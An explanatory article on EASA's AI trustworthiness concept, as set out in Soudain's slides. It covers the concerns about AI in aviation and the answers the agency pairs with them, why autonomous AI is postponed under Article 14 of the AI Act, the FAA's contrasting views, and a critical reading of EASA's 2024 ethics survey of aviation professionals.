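Soudain makes his fullest argument in the slides he prepared in the first half of 2024 for an event identified only as an "Open Session". He lists seven concerns about AI in aviation and gives "the AI trustworthiness concept", which has several parts, as EASA's response. The table pairs each concern with the part that seems to answer it, and adds an invented example about a system that finds runways.

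| Concern | EASA's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development assurance does not suit systems that learn | Learning assurance | The team justifies each step of the training. |
| A specification made through data may be incomplete | Data management | The team lists the conditions its images must cover, and finds that it has none taken in snow. |
| Model bias and variance | AI model assurance | The team trains on several different subsets of the images and checks that the resulting networks agree. |
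| Guarantees are needed, including against unintended behaviour | AI model assurance | The team measures how far a small change in brightness moves the detected runway. |
| Behaviour is hard to predict and explain | AI explainability | The display warns the crew when the estimate is unreliable. |
| Human and machine share authority | Human-AI teaming | The procedures settle who may break off the landing. |
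| The system may adapt | No learning in service for now | The team fixes the network's weights before approval. |

The second concern underlies several others. If every runway in the training images has fresh white markings, the team has in effect specified them without anyone deciding to, and somebody has to examine the data to notice.

"Bias" here means statistical bias, which occurs when a network is too simple for its task. EASA deals with unfair treatment of people separately, under ethics. The ethics page in the slides EASA published from the 2023 AI Days also covers privacy, people's attachment to AI systems and the loss of skills.

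Unintended behaviour is harder to find in a neural network than in ordinary software, where structural coverage can expose it. A network has no separate piece of code for each behaviour, so an unwanted response to a wet motorway, for example, can remain hidden until an image triggers it. Robustness tests help, but they cover only the kinds of change the team thought of.

In its July 2024 slides, the agency suggests considering the timeliness, understandability, level of abstraction and validity of explanations. A pilot a few seconds from touchdown needs a plain warning that the runway position is unreliable, while an engineer investigating the same landing a week later may want to know which parts of the image influenced the network.

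Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientist for AI, told the 2024 AI Days that the FAA would not personify AI and viewed it as a tool. That fits poorly with EASA's talk of "teaming", although a good procedure for handing over control would be useful whatever the machine is called. Pham also noted that the FAA has authority only over safety, so an American equivalent of EASA's ethics assessment looks unlikely. The two authorities were closer on systems that keep learning in service, which Pham called premature to consider.

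Many techniques exist for making networks robust and explainable, but Yann Pequignot, a researcher who spoke on Soudain's panel at the ICAO fair, called the underlying questions "hard to answer reliably in general". They become more manageable with a clearly specified task, good data and people who know the subject. Pequignot's point is a fair criticism of any general list of remedies, including EASA's, and a good reason for the agency to test its guidance on particular systems.

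The concerns and answers are agency policy, and nothing indicates that they are Soudain's personal views. EASA's slides from May 2023 already included a page on the main challenges of AI, in the section that seems to match his talk.

### Why autonomous AI has to wait

In his slides, Soudain labels autonomous AI "Level 3C or 4" and leaves it to future work, "if considered acceptable" under Article 14 of the AI Act.

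The condition follows from the Act's definitions, which André, an official in the European Commission's AI Office, explained at the 2024 AI Days. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws and requires a third-party conformity assessment. Those laws include aviation legislation, so a system that flies an airliner would almost certainly qualify. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. A system that is "autonomous" in the sense that nobody can oversee it would not meet that requirement.

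Level 3B is already close to that line, since nobody supervises the system during the operation, yet EASA planned guidance for it. In the same slides, Peter Hecker, the chair of EASA's Scientific Committee, suggested that paragraph 3 of the article might be the key to reconciling the two at Level 3. That paragraph makes the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, and lets the manufacturer build some of those measures into the product. For a delivery drone, it might be enough for people to approve the area in advance and keep a means of stopping the flight. Hecker presented this as an idea to investigate further, and said that EASA still needed to distinguish "advanced automation" from "autonomy".

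One possible distinction is who sets the goal. In EASA's 2023 slides, the words "predefined operational goal" appear beside the AI levels, which suggests that even an unsupervised Level 3 system pursues a goal set by people. A drone could then choose its landing spot and still be at Level 3, but it would be beyond Level 3 if it chose its own mission.

The postponement is also agency policy. The 2023 slides already had a "3C" with a question mark, in what was Leroy's part, judging by the order of the programme. EASA later named human oversight under Article 14 as the principle behind its whole roadmap.

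Others at the 2023 conference disagreed about how far AI should replace people. Luuk van Dijk of Daedalean, EASA's partner in the neural network studies, described a plan for "replacing and outperforming the human pilot on every measurable dimension". Marc Baumgartner, speaking for the international federation of air traffic controllers, did not expect technology to take over air traffic control in the coming decades. EASA left the question open, which let it continue working with both.

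### Interviews and press reports

Few of Soudain's public statements are recorded in his own words. In October 2024 he told the Toulouse conference that EASA had a framework in place for certifying a Level 1 system in 2025, according to a journalist's paraphrase in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024). He has also given early 2026 as a possible date for the first traffic detection system, so the 2025 forecast was probably too optimistic.

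In his 2021 slides, Soudain linked to two interviews as examples of how the agency promoted its AI work. One is on FlyInstinct's website and, judging by the link, is about adapting regulation to AI. The other is on YouTube. He did not say who gave them. As project manager, he most likely did, but the links alone reveal nothing new about his opinions.

His clearest direct quotations are in press releases. They include his comment on the first Daedalean study in 2020 and a statement about trust that he made in September 2025, when EASA published a survey on the ethics of AI. Aerospace Testing International repeated the statement the next day but included nothing new from him.

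### The ethics survey and his comment on it

Soudain said that AI offers "tremendous opportunities" for safety and efficiency, "but trust is critical". In his view, the survey showed the importance of a balanced regulatory framework that gives citizens the highest level of safety while fostering innovation and competitiveness.

He knew the survey well because he was one of three reviewers of the full report by Berlenga (2025) in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*. The survey ran for three weeks, closed in January 2024 and received 231 valid responses. Respondents had to be aviation professionals whose work involved AI or was affected by it. They read eight invented scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each on a scale from 1 to 7. Berlenga averaged the three ratings into one score.

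| Scenario | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| A controller works in a team with AI | 4.71 |
| AI assigns crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 |
| AI can break off a landing automatically | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| AI assists with maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's physiological data | 4.18 |
| AI replaces a controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight (comfort: 3.62) |

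The average across all three ratings was 4.4, on a scale whose midpoint is 4. In its press release, EASA called this the average acceptance and interpreted it as "cautious optimism", but acceptance alone averaged 4.34, and "undecided" would be at least as good a description. Berlenga was less upbeat, concluding that there was a long way to go before professionals would see these systems as ethically responsible.

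EASA also reported that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario by rating their acceptance between 1 and 3, but the report's own count is 171 out of 231, or 74%. This figure makes respondents sound more hostile than they were, because each person had eight scenarios to object to. If only 16% had rejected each scenario, independently of the others, about 75% (1 − 0.84⁸) would still have rejected at least one. The same people probably objected to several, so the rejection rate for a typical scenario was likely higher than 16%.

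The sample is another limitation, because EASA sent the survey to its own AI community and advertised it online, so people chose whether to take part. About 81% of the respondents were men, 77.5% were senior professionals, and 76% worked directly with AI. They may well have been more comfortable with the technology than the average mechanic or pilot. The 17% who worked for national aviation authorities might have raised support for regulation a little, but hardly enough to explain why at least 80% of respondents wanted rules in every scenario where the survey asked about them. EASA was the most popular choice to oversee those rules.

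These figures give some support to Soudain's emphasis on trust, which had the lowest average of the three ratings, at 4.28. They give much less support to his point about balance, because the survey questions covered the need for rules and who should enforce them, not competitiveness. One suggestion from respondents, however, was a framework that would let companies invest in AI. His point about balance is closer to the roadmap's aim of supporting European industry. The survey also didn't cover the citizens he mentioned, though EASA planned a second one for the general public.
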